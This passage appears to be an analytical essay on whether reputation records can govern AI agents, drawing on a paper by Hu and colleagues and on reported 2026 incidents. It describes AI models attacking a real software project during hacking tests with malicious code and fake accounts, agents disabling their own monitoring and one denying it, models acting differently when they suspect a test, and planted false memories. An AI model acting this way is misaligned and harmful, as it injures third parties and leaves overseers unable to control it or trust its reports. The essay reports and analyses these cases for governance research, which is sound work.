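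Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that the loop needs and argue that people meet them largely because each person has one body that lasts, suffers and is hard to copy.

| Condition | A human seller | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The same person stands behind the name. | The operator can replace every part behind the name. |
| Continuous behaviour | Habits usually change slowly. | A new model or prompt can change behaviour at once. |
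| Repeated dealings | Customers can meet the same seller again. | The agent that returns may behave like a different one. |
| Memory | Both sides remember what happened. | The operator can wipe or edit the agent's memory. |
| Visible conduct | Others see it or hear about it. | An agent may behave differently in a test. |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing work and standing hurts. | The agent may carry no lasting effect into its next job. |
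| Costly replacement | A new identity means giving up contacts and history. | The operator can start a new copy in seconds. |
| Social learning | Other sellers notice the punishment. | Other copies may never learn of it. |

### How an agent can shed its reputation

Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to four features of language-model agents. The first is that an agent is made of parts, including a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can change any of them while keeping the agent's name. They object that identifiers like the one Chan and colleagues proposed label the agent but not the parts inside it. This objection is partly unfair, because part of that identifier changes when the model does, but the same identifier could still cover two very different prompts.

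An agent's character is also easy to change. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. A model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so punishment does not change it the way experience changes a person. An operator could write in an agent's memory that it had been punished, and the agent might apologise, but the lesson would be lost once the operator cleared the memory. Attackers can also tamper with the memory, and one method of planting false memories succeeded 98.2% of the time.

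Copying an agent costs almost nothing. An operator can abandon a badly rated agent and start an identical one with no history, or keep a well-rated agent's name and run a worse agent under it. A rival can imitate a well-rated agent, modify the copy and benefit from the resemblance. An agent can also earn a reputation quickly. It might process 1,000 refunds of $5 correctly in an afternoon and use the rating to win a $50,000 job, which it then abuses.

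Hu and colleagues warn that such ratings could do harm. Customers would trust highly rated agents with more important work, and blame could shift from the operator, whom a regulator can act against, to a score that nobody is responsible for.

The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Lawyers have proposed holding each state responsible separately, treating the states as symptoms, or holding the one body responsible, and courts have not settled on an answer. The comparison helps frame the question of what a record should attach to. But unlike a person with the disorder, an AI agent usually has an operator who chose its personality states and profits from them.

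That difference weakens the paper's conclusion that reputation cannot govern agents. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies also lack bodies but still care about their reputations. They reply that corporate reputation ultimately depends on people, since shareholders can lose money and employees can lose jobs. The same is true of the booking platform. If nine incidents became public, hotels and guests might leave, and the platform's managers would have a reason to act even if the agent had none.

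Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works when someone can identify the operator. They expect it to work less well through long chains of delegation, and to fail for agents with no owner. For those cases, they see the A-corp, which would put a company's assets behind the agent, as a useful complement to their own argument. They also accept that a large enough deposit could make fake identities unprofitable, though they consider this economic regulation rather than reputation.

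### The AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well several models could hack a simulated network. One of them, Mythos 5, instead targeted a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

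Some of the challenges had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with that fault, the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, UK AISI had published its finding of cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. That finding gave the Institute good reason to limit what the agents could reach, though it did not predict an attack on a third party.

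In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour was specific to one model. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
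| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A model's record was a poor guide to how its successor would behave. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 had. OpenAI's later models attacked more often than their predecessors, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. A rule that passed each model's record on to its successor would have been too harsh on Mythos 5.1 and too generous to GPT-6 Astra.

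The two models that scored zero also differed in their written reasoning. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often where those obstacles were missing.

Even the improvement in the Claude models is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be under test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, and found that adding training tasks on alignment reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

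In Anthropic's own simulation, based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A buyer who saw only that result would expect Mythos 5.1 to misbehave in nearly one run in three, while the Institute's test suggests about one in 300. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, which may account for much of the gap. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, so the order of the models looks more reliable than any single rate.

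The newer results could also be evidence in court that a safer model was possible. American courts generally exclude evidence of improvements made after an injury when it is offered to prove negligence or a defect, but they can admit it if the defendant disputes that a safer design was feasible.

### When the model, prompt, memory or tools change

Another of the Institute's experiments kept the memory the same but changed the model. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary so that they don't run out of room. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and had several models continue from there in a simulation. All except Opus 5.5 sometimes continued the attack.

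In the 100 challenges, where the opening summary described only failed attempts, GPT-5.5 had never attempted delivery and Mythos 5.1 almost never had. The two experiments differed in other ways, but an agent's conduct seems to depend on its inherited memory as well as on its model. A platform that installs a safer model and lets it read the old agent's notes may get some of the old behaviour back.

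The researchers also added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. This large drop after one change to the text shows how much an agent's record can depend on its instructions.

For the booking platform, the relevance of the nine earlier incidents depends on what it changes:

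| Change | What the nine incidents still show |
|---|---|
| New model | The dashboard still rewards false withdrawals, so another model might find the same trick. |
| New system prompt | The model takes the shortcut under at least one set of instructions. |
| Cleared memory | The agent has lost any notes about the trick, but whatever first led it there remains. |
| No tool for recording withdrawals | The old trick is impossible, though the agent may look for another way to close files. |

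A short clean record after a change proves little. If the new agent still went wrong on 9% of nights, it would have a 39% chance of getting through ten nights without an incident (0.91 to the power of 10). That chance would fall below 5% only over a run of 32 nights. Until the new agent has had 32 clean nights, the platform should give the old record some weight, particularly if only the wording of the prompt changed.

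A record used for prediction belongs mainly to the configuration, meaning the model together with its prompt, tools and memory. The model's record across all customers is a reasonable starting point for a new configuration. Unless a running copy passes its memory to the next one, its record is mostly useful for tracing a particular act, because the copy may run for less than a day.

### An agent's account of its own conduct

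In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened the systems that monitored them. One agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that in a task on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering automated ones. Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI did not rank these incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), but they matter for record-keeping because one agent falsely denied what it had done.

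An agent's answers can also depend on when someone asks and who will see them. In the Institute's replays, once the summary contained about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked when it resumed the job. In its study of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

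Written reasoning is better evidence than a final report, but it can mislead too. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The Institute still considers the written reasoning crucial to its investigation. An investigator can read such reasoning closely and check it against the record of what the agent did.

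A history built from the agent's morning reports could mislead the booking platform. If the agent reports each morning that the guests withdrew their claims, nine nights of false withdrawals will look like nine excellent nights, and the platform will have no warning before the tenth. A usable history needs facts from outside the agent, such as the guests' own messages, complaints and payments.

### Monitoring in place of ratings

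Instead of rating agents after the event, Hu and colleagues would constrain them in advance. Their proposal has three parts:

- Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, and any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation.
- Software would compare the agent's actions with its declared purpose as it worked.
- If the agent departed from that purpose, the system would automatically restrict, isolate or stop it.

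A proof of configuration could show that nobody had swapped the model, while keeping a company's prompt secret. But Hu and colleagues leave open how large a change must be to reset the agent's record. For example, the booking agent might add a note to its memory after every job. If each note reset the record, the record would never cover more than one job. But if notes were exempt, an attacker could plant a false memory without triggering a new evaluation.

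Some evidence supports monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught and blocked the behaviour in its incidents. A separate monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A monitor should therefore check actions as well as reasoning, and the OpenAI cases show why an agent must not be able to switch it off.

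Hu and colleagues say that agents have no privacy interests in the relevant sense, and that a monitor would check compliance, not the content of people's conversations. The two will be difficult to separate in practice, because software can't tell whether a guest really withdrew a claim without reading what the guest wrote.

### Whose name the record should carry

Of the record's uses, proving what a company knew is the least affected by changes to the agent. Replacing every part of the agent does not erase what the platform's staff learned from the nine incidents, or what a developer learned from the reports it received. That part of the record should therefore stay attached to the company whenever the model or the agent's name changes.

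A record of an agent's past behaviour can still support predictions, though weaker ones. A useful record would name the agent's configuration and the type of job. A new version would get a better record by passing tests on the jobs where the old version failed.

Deterrence through the agent's own reputation has the least support, because the platform could replace a badly rated agent the same evening. The platform would find it harder to escape a rating in its own name, and the people threatened by that rating could change the dashboard.
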